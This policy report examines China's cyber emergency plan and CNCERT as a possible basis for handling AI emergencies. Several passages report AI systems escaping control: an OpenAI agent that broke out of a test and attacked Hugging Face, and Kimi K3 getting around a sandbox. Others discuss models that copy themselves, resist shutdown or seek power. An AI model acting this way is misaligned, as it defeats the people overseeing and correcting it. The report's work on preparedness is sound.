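# China's cybersecurity emergency system as a model for AI emergencies: CNCERT and the 2017 national plan

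## Why China's cyber emergency system is considered for AI

In June 2017, China's central cyberspace authorities published the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (the 2017 plan). Under the plan, officials grade incidents by severity, issue colour-coded warnings and take on fixed duties during an incident. A technical centre, CNCERT, monitors networks and passes on warnings. Since 2025, China's leaders have also asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for artificial intelligence, and much of the early work has gone to bodies that already deal with cyber incidents.

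### Emergency plans and their four phases

In Chinese government, an emergency plan is a scheme that an organisation writes in advance so that it can respond to a sudden incident lawfully, quickly and in good order, and limit the damage. This closely follows the definition in the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知* (2024), which sets the rules for managing such plans. Governments at every level and their departments write them, as do companies, village and neighbourhood bodies, and social organisations. Each government from the county level up has a general plan, special plans for particular kinds of incident, and plans for individual departments.

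The legal basis is the Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024), which the legislature passed in 2007 and revised in June 2024. The revised version took effect on 1 November 2024 (Wei, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, 2024). The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents, a Chinese term for events such as crime, terrorism and unrest. An event qualifies if it happens suddenly, calls for emergency measures, and causes or may cause serious harm to society. The law can therefore apply to an AI threat before it has harmed anyone.

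The law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness. Officials survey and register hazards, write plans, rehearse them and lay in supplies.
2. Monitoring and early warning. Departments pool their data, look for early signs of trouble, and issue a warning in one of four colours when an incident becomes likely.
3. Response and rescue. The organisation where the incident began acts first and reports upwards, and Party and government leaders take command at a level that depends on the severity.
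4. Recovery and reconstruction. Governments compensate, repair and investigate. After the gravest incidents the State Council, China's cabinet, sends its own team or the central leadership authorises a department to lead the inquiry, and the findings serve as grounds for holding people responsible.

These details come from the national general plan, usually called the National Emergency Response Plan in English, whose text Xinhua published in February 2025 under the title *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Its operational chapter follows the same four steps. Command is assigned mainly by territory. As a rule, provinces take charge of incidents in the two highest grades, and cities and counties handle the rest. When an incident crosses a boundary, the governments on either side act jointly or the next authority up takes over. This works for a flood or a factory explosion, which has a definite location,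 but it is less clear which county should take charge when the problem is in an AI model that people across the country use online.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe how the phases might apply to AI. In the first phase, developers would decide in advance which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. In the second, they would test their models for those capabilities and watch for suspicious queries, while companies that rent out computing power would look for models copying themselves. Response would mean cutting off access to a model or to the hardware it runs on. Recovery would mean investigating what failed, then holding rehearsals based on past incidents and near-misses. The researchers focus mostly on the early phases, which they compare to focusing on fire-resistant building codes rather than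 fire escapes.

### The agencies

Six bodies come up again and again in this field:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, and coordinates the handling of cyber, data and information security emergencies.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and industry, including the security of the carriers' networks.
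- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, ranks networks by sensitivity and oversees the protection of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems in sectors such as energy, finance and transport whose failure would seriously harm the country.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, with an interest in foreign hacking and, lately, in foreign AI models.
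- TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which also writes China's AI safety standards and guides.
- CNCERT, in full the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China, is the national technical centre for cyber incidents.

The agencies' responsibilities have shifted over time. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo, introducing DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of a police ministry document, described years of wrangling after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Under that law, the CAC, created only in 2014, was to oversee critical infrastructure together with each sector's regulators. The Ministry of Public Security already had its own decade-old protection scheme and never fully gave it up. By September 2020, in Webster and Triolo's reading, the ministry had won the main role in infrastructure protection, though the CAC kept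 its security reviews of technology purchases. An AI incident at a power company could therefore concern the CAC as AI regulator, the police as protector of the grid's networks, and the energy authorities.

The Ministry of Emergency Management is not among the six. It has coordinated the country's emergency plans since a reorganisation in 2018, according to the Xuancheng Petition Bureau's *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读* (2024), an interview with one of the ministry's officials. But its operational work covers workplace accidents and natural disasters. The State Council's programme for modernising the emergency system up to 2030 has the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) summarises the programme's tasks in workplace safety and disaster relief and does not mention AI as a hazard. If any Chinese institutions are currently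 responsible for AI emergencies, they are the ones that handle cybersecurity.

### How AI entered emergency policy

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 was the first new version in nearly 20 years. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it jointly, a high rank for such a document, as the Peking University Institute of Urban Governance's *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025) pointed out. AI appears in it once as a source of danger. In the passage on monitoring, the drafters told local governments and departments to strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of things, beginning with weather, water and earthquakes and ending with financial anomalies, network data security and "AI security". (The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security.)

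Some writers outside China have read a lot into this entry. Zhang and colleagues described the list as one of areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention", and took the entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. In the official text, that phrase belongs to a separate clause about combining professional monitoring with enlisting ordinary people to watch for hazards. The list also includes traffic conditions and plant pests, so being on it does not imply catastrophe. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler went further in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, calling China the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis.

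The February plan divides emergencies into the same four classes as the law and gives examples of each, but none of the examples involves AI. Cyber, network data and information security incidents are listed as accidents, alongside industrial and nuclear ones. The plan makes the CAC responsible for coordinating the response to these three kinds of digital incident and assigns no ministry responsibility for AI. The examples are not exhaustive, so an AI incident could still fit under one of the headings. Officials must also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary, which would surely include an AI catastrophe. But by itself, the February plan in effect instructs officials to watch AI without specifying what they should do next.

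Two months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the state media account in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In that translation, Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called on officials to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese phrase translated as "technology monitoring", 技术监测 in *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, can mean either monitoring the technology or monitoring by technical means. Zhang and colleagues translated it as "technical monitoring".

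Anyone who works in Chinese emergency management would recognise the vocabulary. Monitoring and warning make up the second phase in the law and response the third, so Xi was asking for AI to have the kind of emergency system that already exists for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. The published account gives no agency, deadline or particular danger, and most of the speech concerned chips, basic research and industrial growth. The speech carries weight because Xi gave it, and ministries treat such formulas as assignments. Nearly the same three items reappeared in the national Five-Year Plan of March 2026, as AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) noted, although the only concrete risks the plan listed were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

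Those examples are far from catastrophic. The main evidence that Chinese authorities also have worse cases in mind is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that TC260 and CNCERT published in September 2024 and expanded a year later. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traced how the concern grew. The 2024 version of the framework stated that a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and seeks power could not be ruled out. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". That September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including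 Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

### What a frontier AI emergency is

A frontier AI emergency is severe, fast-moving harm, or an imminent threat of it, from a highly capable general-purpose AI model. The harm can come from misuse, when people use the model for destructive purposes, or from loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disaster relief. An emergency can begin well before such losses occur, while there is still time to prevent them.

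Someone without specialist training could misuse a model by persuading it to coach them through making a biological weapon. The model would be running normally, its operator would not have been hacked, and the first outward sign might be a suspicious order for materials or a cluster of sick patients.

Loss of control has already occurred on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents had escaped from confinement during a security test, reached the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). A full emergency would involve a more capable system that copied itself onto machines its developer could not reach and resisted attempts to switch it off. The danger extends to Chinese models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company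 Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne.

These cases are hard for a cyber incident system to handle, for different reasons. Grundy and Sadler note that Australian officials define a cyber incident by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. They say that coaching a weapon-maker damages none of the three. They say the same of a model that evades its operator and replicates, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour and not from a compromised system. The July episode partly contradicts this second point, because on Hugging Face's side it was an intrusion, which a cyber response team would have known how to handle. It is much less clear what such a team could have done about the agent itself, on OpenAI's side.

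CAICT, a Chinese research institute with government ties, raised similar doubts in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It wrote that AI security differs from traditional cyber and data security because the risks arise in more varied and complex places, defences are still exploratory, testing is harder, and existing management mechanisms adapt poorly. But the CAC, TC260 and CNCERT are already working on AI, and they have duty officers, reporting channels and years of practice that a new system would have to start without. The question is which parts of the cyber system would also work when someone uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, or when a model escapes control and runs on rented servers.

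## How the 2017 plan grades, warns and responds

The 2017 plan specifies who assesses a cyber incident, who warns others about it and who takes command. The Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs, the Party body behind the CAC, released it on 27 June 2017. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) lists the plan's stated aims as handling incidents better, limiting the damage, and protecting the public interest, national security and social order.

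### History and current status

Officials had the plan for almost six months before the public saw it. Ning, Wu and colleagues, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, date the formal notice to 10 January 2017, and according to USITO's *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, governments at every level received the text that month. They already had it when the WannaCry ransomware reached China in May and, as Xinhua (2017) reported, paralysed online payments at petrol stations. The 2017 plan apparently replaced an earlier national plan for "network and information security incidents", which is cited in an older Shanghai scheme, *上海市网络与信息安全事件专项应急预案*.

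The plan required provinces to upgrade their networks and build teams of experts within a centralised reporting system, as The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017) reported. Provinces and ministries also had to write their own matching plans, and MIIT published one for public networks in November 2017, according to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*. Cities, counties and universities followed. One of the fullest local versions is *广元市网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2022), from Guangyuan, a city in Sichuan. These plans repeat much of the national wording, so they are a good guide to how the rules work in practice, although each changes some details.

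No revised edition of the national plan appears to have come out since 2017. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of the country's cybersecurity work published in the official cyberspace magazine in September, still listed the plan as a foundation of the emergency system, alongside newer rules on reporting incidents. County plans from 2023, including those of Cangxi in Sichuan and Baoqing in Heilongjiang, also name the national plan as their basis. The CAC is supposed to review the plan about once a year and revise it when necessary.

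Nearly everything around the cyber plan has changed since it was issued in 2017. In March 2018 the Party upgraded the leading group to a permanent commission. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* called this change more than cosmetic. The current rules on managing emergency plans and the current national general plan are also newer than the cyber plan. In October 2025 the legislature made its first major amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, adding a call for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI. On 6 November 2026 it amended the Emergency Response Law again, along with 14 other laws, with immediate effect. The presidential order announcing the decision (2026) does not list the changes. A plan for AI incidents would now have a firmer basis in law than the cyber plan had in 2017.

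### What counts as an incident

The plan defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data in them and also has a negative effect on society. The cause may be human action, a defect or failure in software or hardware, a natural disaster, or something else. China University of Mining and Technology uses the same definition in its campus plan and credits it to the national plan.

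The definition depends on the damage, regardless of who or what caused it. It covers a flooded data centre, and also a break-in by an autonomous AI agent, even if no person ordered it. Like the Australian definition, it does not cover dangerous behaviour by an AI model unless that behaviour damages a network, system or data.

The plan sorts incidents into named categories. Guangyuan's annex gives examples of each:

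- Harmful programs, such as viruses, worms, trojans and botnets.
- Network attacks, such as denial of service, the use of backdoors or software flaws, scanning and phishing.
- Information destruction, which covers data that someone alters, fakes, leaks, steals or loses.
- Information-content incidents.
- Failures of equipment or facilities, including sabotage and faults in supporting systems.
- Disasters that damage networks.
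- Anything else that meets the definition.

Xinhua counted six categories because it left out the last. Its English report also mistranslated the first as "pernicious procedural incidents", because the Chinese word *chengxu* can mean a procedure or a computer program. Unlike the older Shanghai plan, the 2017 list has no separate category for attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and utilities. Such attacks have to go under one of the general headings.

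Information-content incidents appear in the list, but officials handle them under a separate plan. Guangyuan's annex defines these as cases in which people endanger national security, social stability or the public interest by using networks to spread legally banned information, organise unlawful gatherings or stir up sensitive issues. Shanghai's current plan also excludes them, along with incidents on classified networks (Shanghai Municipality, 2019). The split makes some sense because removing posts takes different people and powers from repairing a server, but it is awkward for generative AI. A case in which a chatbot helped thousands of people spread a banned rumour would probably go to the content plan, while one in which it privately coached someone making a weapon would not fit easily under either plan.

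### The four grades

The Emergency Response Law sorts accidents, including cyber incidents, into four grades based on the harm to society, the area affected and similar factors. The 2017 plan uses the same four grades: general, relatively serious, serious and extremely serious. An incident falls into one of the upper three grades if it meets any one of three tests.

One test is how badly an incident disrupts important networks and systems. The incident is extremely serious if they suffer widespread paralysis and can no longer do their work, serious if a long interruption or partial paralysis greatly reduces their capacity, and relatively serious if an interruption clearly reduces their efficiency. Another test covers the loss, theft, alteration or faking of state secrets, sensitive information or key data. The last covers other threats to national security, public order, the economy or the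 public interest. An incident below these levels that still poses some threat is classed as general.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Under the data test and the catch-all, an incident is extremely serious if it poses an extremely serious threat, which does not help an official choose a grade. The catch-all can raise an event's grade only if the event is already a cyber incident, so it is narrower than it looks.

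Guangyuan's annex is a little more concrete about damage to systems. It measures a loss by what the affected organisation would have to spend to restore normal service and undo the harm. At the top grade, the organisation cannot bear the cost. At the second, the cost is huge but bearable, and at the third it is large but entirely bearable. This measure can mislead, because a rich payment company might easily afford to repair a failure that stopped millions of people from buying food. An official would then have to rely on the wording about paralysis or the catch-all to justify a high grade.

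Local versions also scale the grades down. At China University of Mining and Technology, a fault in key network equipment that cuts off the whole campus for more than 36 hours is "extremely serious". That is reasonable for a university, but the label covers much smaller incidents there than it does nationally, so anyone receiving a report has to know which scale the sender used. The *网络安全事件分级指南*, a national grading guide from 2023, keeps the plan's qualitative wording and adds numerical thresholds.

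### Who is in charge

The central Party commission for cyberspace has overall leadership. Under it, the CAC coordinates the national response, while MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the state secrecy authorities and others handle incidents within their remits. Every ministry is responsible for prevention, monitoring, reporting and response in its sector. In each province, the cyberspace office coordinates the same tasks under the provincial Party committee's cyber body.

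Two structures connect these organisations. The National Cybersecurity Emergency Office is a permanent office within the CAC. It collects reports, coordinates across provinces and ministries, and directs the national technical support teams. The national command headquarters is temporary, and leaders set it up only when an extremely serious incident requires it. The emergency office then becomes its secretariat. For these incidents, the 2017 plan is therefore more centralised than the general plan, which usually leaves command to the provinces.

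Guangyuan's plan shows how many bodies can be involved even in one city. The police monitor critical information infrastructure and investigate crimes. The state security bureau deals with infiltration and theft of secrets, and the telecoms office deals with carriers and internet companies. The industry bureau covers industrial networks, and the bureau for culture, broadcasting and tourism spot-checks critical infrastructure. When the city sets up a headquarters, the city leader responsible for cyber affairs commands it.

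In Shanghai, by contrast, an emergency centre in the city's police bureau organises the early response to all emergencies. For a serious or extremely serious cyber incident, the city's cyberspace commission becomes the headquarters. Shanghai also leaves the recovery of basic telecoms networks to another plan. A company with offices in both cities would therefore deal with different organisations in an emergency, even though both cities' plans are based on the same national plan.

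### Warnings and responses

Warning colours and response levels are easy to mix up because both scales have four steps. The colour shows how bad a threatened incident could become, while the response level depends on the grade of an incident that has already happened.

| Incident grade | Warning colour | Who may issue the warning | Response level | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely serious | Red | National emergency office | I | National command headquarters |
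| Serious | Orange | Province or ministry | II | Province or ministry concerned |
| Relatively serious | Yellow | Province or ministry | III | Local authority or department concerned |
| General | Blue | Province or ministry | IV | Local authority or department concerned |

If a threat crosses provinces, ministries or sectors, the national office issues the warning, whatever its colour. Provinces can let lower levels of government issue some of their warnings. In Guangyuan, the city office issues yellow warnings, as well as blue warnings for threats that affect several counties or sectors. Counties and city departments issue the other blue warnings.

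The scales partly overlap, because the plan ties each colour to an incident of the matching grade that "has occurred or may occur". An attack that has already happened in one place can therefore prompt a warning to everyone else.

Monitoring comes first. Whoever runs a system is responsible for it, so operators watch their own networks, sector regulators supervise them, and important findings go to the emergency office. A province or ministry that believes a serious or extremely serious incident is possible must promptly tell the national office. It must also directly notify any organisations that need to protect themselves at once. Each warning includes the incident type, colour, start time, likely reach, what to look out for, the steps to take with time limits, and the issuing body.

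What happens next depends on the colour:

- **Red.** The national office brings in experts, follows developments, prepares countermeasures and arranges resources. The provinces and departments concerned keep staff on duty around the clock. Technical support teams go on standby, work out how to deal with the threat, and check their vehicles, equipment and software.
- **Orange.** The province or ministry concerned starts its own plan, assesses and limits the risk, and keeps the national office informed. Support teams stay reachable and check their equipment. Guangyuan also requires round-the-clock duty at this level.
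- **Yellow and blue.** Local authorities or departments start their own plans and guide the operators. In Guangyuan, they assess the risk, prepare their technical teams and report important developments to the city.

The body that issued a warning also decides when to lift it. The national office may order red-warning duties during major meetings and events, even if no specific threat has been found.

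The plan has a separate procedure for responding to incidents. The affected organisation must act at once to limit the damage, keep evidence and report the incident, without waiting for it to be graded. The responsible authorities then make an initial judgement, and if the incident looks serious or extremely serious, they report it to the national office immediately.

At level I, leaders set up the national headquarters, which takes unified command. The national office and the affected provinces and ministries work around the clock. The provinces and ministries also send staff to the national office, check whether the incident has reached their own systems, and carry out the headquarters' decisions. At level II, the province or ministry concerned decides on the response and runs it, asking the national office for outside help if needed. The local authority or department handles levels III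 and IV under its own plan. Reuters (2017) reported that the plan also requires the relevant departments to open international channels of communication when a threat comes from abroad.

Guangyuan has only three response levels. The third covers both relatively serious and general incidents, which counties or departments normally handle themselves. The city can take over such an incident if it spreads widely or could become much worse through bad handling, but only after the city's Party cyber commission agrees.

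At the highest level of Guangyuan's plan, officials track the incident and check how far it has spread. They contain it, back up data, look for remaining weaknesses and restore service, and they may requisition equipment from companies and individuals in return for compensation. The police and other agencies collect evidence, and the city's propaganda department directs public announcements. Other departments and organisations need approval to release information. This rule prevents contradictory statements but could delay a useful warning to the public.

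### Ending a response, and learning from it

A level I response ends when the headquarters approves a recommendation from the national office. The province or ministry concerned ends a level II response itself and informs the national office. In Guangyuan, a response can end only when the emergency work has finished, the effects are fading and the remaining risk is under effective control, so getting a system running again is not enough.

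A review follows, in principle within 30 days of the end of the response. It covers the cause, nature and effects of the incident and who was responsible, and recommends penalties and improvements. The national office organises the review of an extremely serious incident. The affected province or ministry reviews less severe incidents itself, but must send the national office its report on a serious one. Self-review is quick and involves people who know the systems, but they also have the most reason to play down any delay in reporting the incident. Under Guangyuan's plan, the findings go up through the hierarchy and there is no step for publishing them, so another city could unknowingly repeat the same mistake.

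Every province and ministry must rehearse its plan at least once a year and report on the exercise to the CAC, which also organises periodic drills with other ministries. The city of Guangyuan sets the same yearly minimum for its counties and city departments. Officials there can be disciplined if they fail to write a plan or hold drills, or if they report an incident late, falsely or not at all. According to Xinhua, the national plan also provides for punishing people who conceal incidents.

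### A worked example: malicious code reaches a payment system

Suppose that one Monday night, malicious code locks files on dozens of computers at a haulage company in one province. Its technicians can disconnect the machines, save copies of the code and report to the local cyberspace office without asking permission. But the night shift might mistake the attack for a failed software update, or a manager might try to restore the files before telling anyone. Punishing concealment does little to speed up reporting by people who haven't yet realised they are under attack.

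By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, two hospitals in the same city have reported the same code, and their booking systems are down. City officials grade the incident as relatively serious, which means a level III response under the national scale. If the province works the way Sichuan does, the city also issues a yellow warning to other organisations. The county and the hospitals' regulator lead the response for now. If the city wants to take command, it may first need its Party commission's approval, and finding the right official can take an hour.

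At noon the provincial office learns of infections in five cities. The damage so far is only relatively serious, but provincial officials think a serious incident could follow, so they issue an orange warning within the province and report to the national office. The response stays at level III. The plan intends the warning to run ahead of the response in this way, because an orange warning is meant to come before serious damage occurs.

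At 4 p.m. specialists discover that the code gets in through a flaw in a remote-maintenance program, which contractors for a national payment system also use. The payment operator is in another province and answers to the central bank. The first province's warning does not apply to it. Provincial officials should notify the operator directly if they know that it uses the program, but they may well not know. Otherwise the information has to go up to the national office and then down through the central bank or a national warning. That route depends largely on the national office connecting the province's report with the risk to the payment sector.

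The national office consults experts and issues a red warning at 9 p.m., covering several provinces and sectors. It tells operators to block the program and install a fix by morning. Support teams go on standby, and the affected departments keep staff on duty overnight. The warning comes five hours after the specialists found the flaw. Some of that time was reasonably spent checking the finding, because a false red warning could make companies shut down healthy systems. The payment operator then loses more time because it is reluctant to change software on a system that handles purchases across the country.

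At 10 a.m. on Wednesday the payment system stops, and shops in every province lose card and phone payments. The operator isolates what it can and tells the central bank, which makes the initial judgement with the national office. An important system can no longer do its work nationwide, which meets the test for an extremely serious incident. The response goes to level I and leaders set up the national headquarters, presumably with the approval of the central Party commission, since the city-level commission has to approve the equivalent step in Guangyuan. If someone at the central bank calls the failure a "partial" outage, the incident could stay at level II for another hour, with the central bank in charge and other ministries only helping.

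The headquarters must then decide whether to disconnect several large banks, which no single ministry could easily do. Disconnecting them would stop the code from spreading further, but it would also cut off the payments that still work. The central bank and the banks carry out the headquarters' order, and provinces look for infected machines in their own territory. The police want copies of the damaged systems before engineers wipe them. Local bank branches may have to wait for approved wording before they can tell customers what has happened.

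Payments resume early on Thursday, but the level I response continues because the code is still on machines in several provinces. The headquarters ends the response on Saturday on the national office's recommendation, and the 30 days for the review start then. The office keeps the separate red warning in force until the following Tuesday, when most operators have installed the fix. The national office leads the review because the incident was extremely serious, so it has to examine its own conduct during the five hours on Tuesday evening as well as the haulage company's on Monday night.

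## What CNCERT monitors and whom it tells

CNCERT finds many of the threats that the national emergency office can warn about, and it checks others reported by telecoms carriers, security companies and members of the public. Telecoms regulators, rather than CNCERT, order companies to block addresses or clean up systems.

### Origins and status

A computer emergency response team is a group of specialists who deal with security incidents on computers and networks. Carnegie Mellon University first used the name in 1988, and many countries now have a national team. China's team, CNCERT, dates from August 2001. The Cyber Policy Portal's entry marks it as officially recognised and repeats its self-description as a "non-governmental non-profit" technical centre.

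That description is easy to misread, because CNCERT has carried out official duties since at least 2009, when MIIT put it in charge of collecting and analysing security reports from the telecoms sector. MIIT gave it further tasks in 2017. In its chapter for the annual report of APCERT, a regional coalition of response teams, CNCERT dropped "non-governmental" and kept "non-profit" (APCERT, 2024). In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described CNCERT as an organisation under the CAC. It probably moved there in the reorganisation of March 2018.

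In 2021, CNCERT had a presence in all 31 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities of mainland China, according to its English profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*. Its branches are separate from the provincial communications administrations, the local telecoms regulators. Neither the profile nor the chapter for APCERT gives the number of staff.

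Within China, CNCERT works with network operators, domain name registrars, security companies, universities and research institutes. It also started two industry groups, the Anti Network-Virus Alliance of China and the China Cyber Threat Governance Alliance. Abroad, it had partnerships with 289 teams in 83 countries and regions in 2023, up from 274 teams in 81 countries and regions in 2021.

Besides handling emergencies, CNCERT tests the security of systems for public bodies and companies and helps write security standards for telecoms. Its role in the AI Safety Governance Framework therefore partly extends its existing work.

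### What it looks for

MIIT defined the threats that this system should catch in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Public Internet Cybersecurity Threat Monitoring and Mitigation Measures* (2017), referred to below as the 2017 threat rules. There are four main kinds:

- Malicious addresses, meaning internet addresses, domain names and links that people use in attacks. These include phishing sites and the servers that control botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines.
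- Malicious programs, such as trojans, viruses and harmful phone apps.
- Weaknesses in products and services, such as flaws in hardware or code, weak passwords and backdoors.
- Systems that an intruder has already entered or taken over, including hijacked computers, leaked data and altered web pages.

A fifth heading covers anything else that threatens cybersecurity. CNCERT's own list of the incidents it accepts also includes denial-of-service attacks, spam and the hijacking of internet routes.

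Many of these threats leave traces that an outsider can see. A hijacked machine usually has to contact its controller for instructions, so analysts who know the controller's address can look for other machines that connect to it. One entry in an August 2026 list, reported in 华侨网's *構成重大威脅！中國發現一批境外惡意網址和IP，涉美、德、荷等國* (2026), gives a web address that resembles a software update site, the numerical address behind it, a location in Mountain View, California, and the name of the malware, MooBot. It also describes how MooBot spreads through known flaws in internet-connected devices. The location is only the server's, and someone in another country could have rented or hijacked it.

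This list came from a separate body, the national notification centre for cyber and information security. A company defending its network therefore has at least two official sources of warnings to follow, and they may cover different threats.

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, each of which announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. In route hijacking, a network falsely announces someone else's block and can draw in traffic meant for the real owner. In 2009, MIIT told carriers to treat it as hijacking when several networks announce the same block and are neither related nor authorised to share it.

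In an October 2026 notice, CNCERT described a case of this kind in which internet users in several provinces were repeatedly redirected to gambling sites. Its analysts concluded that the attackers had used a network outside China to announce false routes and had altered the data that translate website names into numerical addresses. The analysts could work this out without access to the users' computers because both kinds of tampering happen on shared parts of the internet.

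### Where the information comes from

CNCERT learns of threats and incidents from four main sources. It runs the "Internet Security Detection Platform" to monitor threats to critical infrastructure such as financial, industrial and mobile networks. Telecoms and internet companies send it reports. Chinese and foreign partners share what they find, and anyone can report an incident by phone, fax, email or website at any hour. CNCERT's English profile gives no details of where the platform's sensors are or how much traffic they cover, so it is hard to judge how much CNCERT would detect without outside reports.

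The companies report under MIIT's 2009 rules on sharing network security information, which took effect on 1 June that year. The rules apply to basic telecoms carriers, larger online service providers that operate across provinces, domain name registries and registrars, the Internet Society of China and the provincial regulators. These organisations must report grave matters within hours and minor ones monthly. CNCERT receives every report directly or as a copy. The 2017 threat rules repealed two older schemes, on botnets and mobile malware, but left this one in place.

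Carriers must report the most types of incident, including blocked or congested connections, failures of international links, hijacked domain names, lost customer data, denial-of-service attacks and malware spreading on their networks. Data centres must report when a website or machine they host becomes infected or takes part in an attack. This requirement would cover an AI agent that attacked other systems from a rented server, if the data centre noticed the attack.

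The 2009 rules had the same four grades and warning colours as the 2017 national plan, but they also set numerical thresholds. For example, an incident was extremely serious if a carrier's fault cut off at least a million internet users across the country for an hour or more. A single botnet of at least a million addresses also qualified if it had an exceptionally large effect on society. Unauthorised access and denial-of-service attacks had no top grade of their own, so they could count as extremely serious only through some other effect, such as a mass outage or a huge loss of customer data.

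These rules also determined who was told about an incident afterwards. An MIIT bureau first reviewed information about incidents in the top three grades and about red, orange and yellow warnings. It then notified the organisations, people or internet users concerned, or had CNCERT do so. CNCERT had to immediately track and analyse every warning it received, but it could circulate only general incidents and blue warnings on its own initiative.

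### How a report becomes an order

The 2017 threat rules, in force since 1 January 2018, set out a procedure for everyday threats:

1. A carrier, internet company, security company or specialist body finds a threat. If the problem is its own, it must deal with it immediately. If others are involved, it must send the details in a set format to MIIT and the provincial regulator.
2. The details go onto a sharing platform that belongs to MIIT. CNCERT builds and runs it, and other organisations' monitoring systems can connect to it.
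3. The regulator asks CNCERT, CAICT or another specialist body to establish whether the threat is real and to recommend what to do.
4. The regulator reviews this advice and can then send out an order. It can tell a carrier or registrar to block or cut off an address, account or phone number, or tell a service provider to remove malicious programs. It can also tell the owner of a flawed or compromised system to repair it.
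5. The company acts by the regulator's deadline and reports the result. The specialist body that assessed the threat checks that the remedy has worked.

Suppose a security company finds a fake bank website. It sends the address to the regulators, and CNCERT's analysts confirm that the site is collecting passwords and recommend blocking it. If the provincial regulator agrees, it instructs the registrar to suspend the domain name and the carriers to block the address. CNCERT then tries to reach the site to check that it is offline. If the site was running on a small company's hijacked server, the regulator can also order the company to repair the server.

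A regulator normally has to send its order in writing or through an electronic channel that the recipient can verify. In an emergency it can telephone first and send the written version later. This saves time at the last step, but CNCERT's assessment and the regulator's review have no fixed time limit. Both could take minutes for a familiar kind of phishing site and much longer for a new kind of threat.

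According to the Chinese text, the owner of a blocked address can appeal within 10 working days, and the regulator has 30 working days to reply. The English translation mistakenly gives 10 days for the reply as well. The rules do not lift the block in the meantime, so a legitimate business could stay offline for six weeks because of an analyst's mistake. CNCERT therefore has good reason to check carefully, even when speed matters.

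The translation also leaves out a step that connects MIIT's routine work with the CAC. If a flawed or compromised system belongs to a Party or government body, or forms part of critical information infrastructure, the regulator must also inform the cyberspace authorities and the organisation above the system's owner. Once an event causes or may cause serious harm to society, the national and telecoms emergency plans apply instead.

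### What CNCERT can do by itself

When someone reports an incident directly to CNCERT, its staff check the evidence, then approach internet providers, registrars and security companies through standing arrangements, without having to wait for a regulator. They also tell the person who reported it whether they accepted the case and what happened. They give priority to incidents that affect the running of the internet, large numbers of users, critical infrastructure or important government bodies, and to those reported by other countries' national teams.

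This informal route is probably faster than an official order, and a registrar has little reason to protect an obvious phishing site. But the route depends on cooperation. A regulator can summon, warn or fine a company that ignores its order, while the threat rules contain no penalty for ignoring a CNCERT recommendation.

CNCERT also advises the public. In June 2026 it published *国家互联网应急中心预警：部分智能体Skills存在“越狱”攻击与恶意挖矿风险*, a notice about harmful add-ons for AI agents. It advised individuals to download add-ons only from official sources and companies to keep a list of approved ones. The notice carried no warning colour and ordered no removals, so a company that read it could reasonably decide to do nothing.

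The division of powers has become more awkward since CNCERT moved to the CAC. Under the 2017 threat rules, MIIT and its provincial counterparts still give carriers their orders, so the people who assess a threat answer to a different authority from those who can have it blocked. They have had years to make this routine for phishing sites, but with a dangerous AI model they would first have to agree on what kind of threat it posed.

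### How much it publishes

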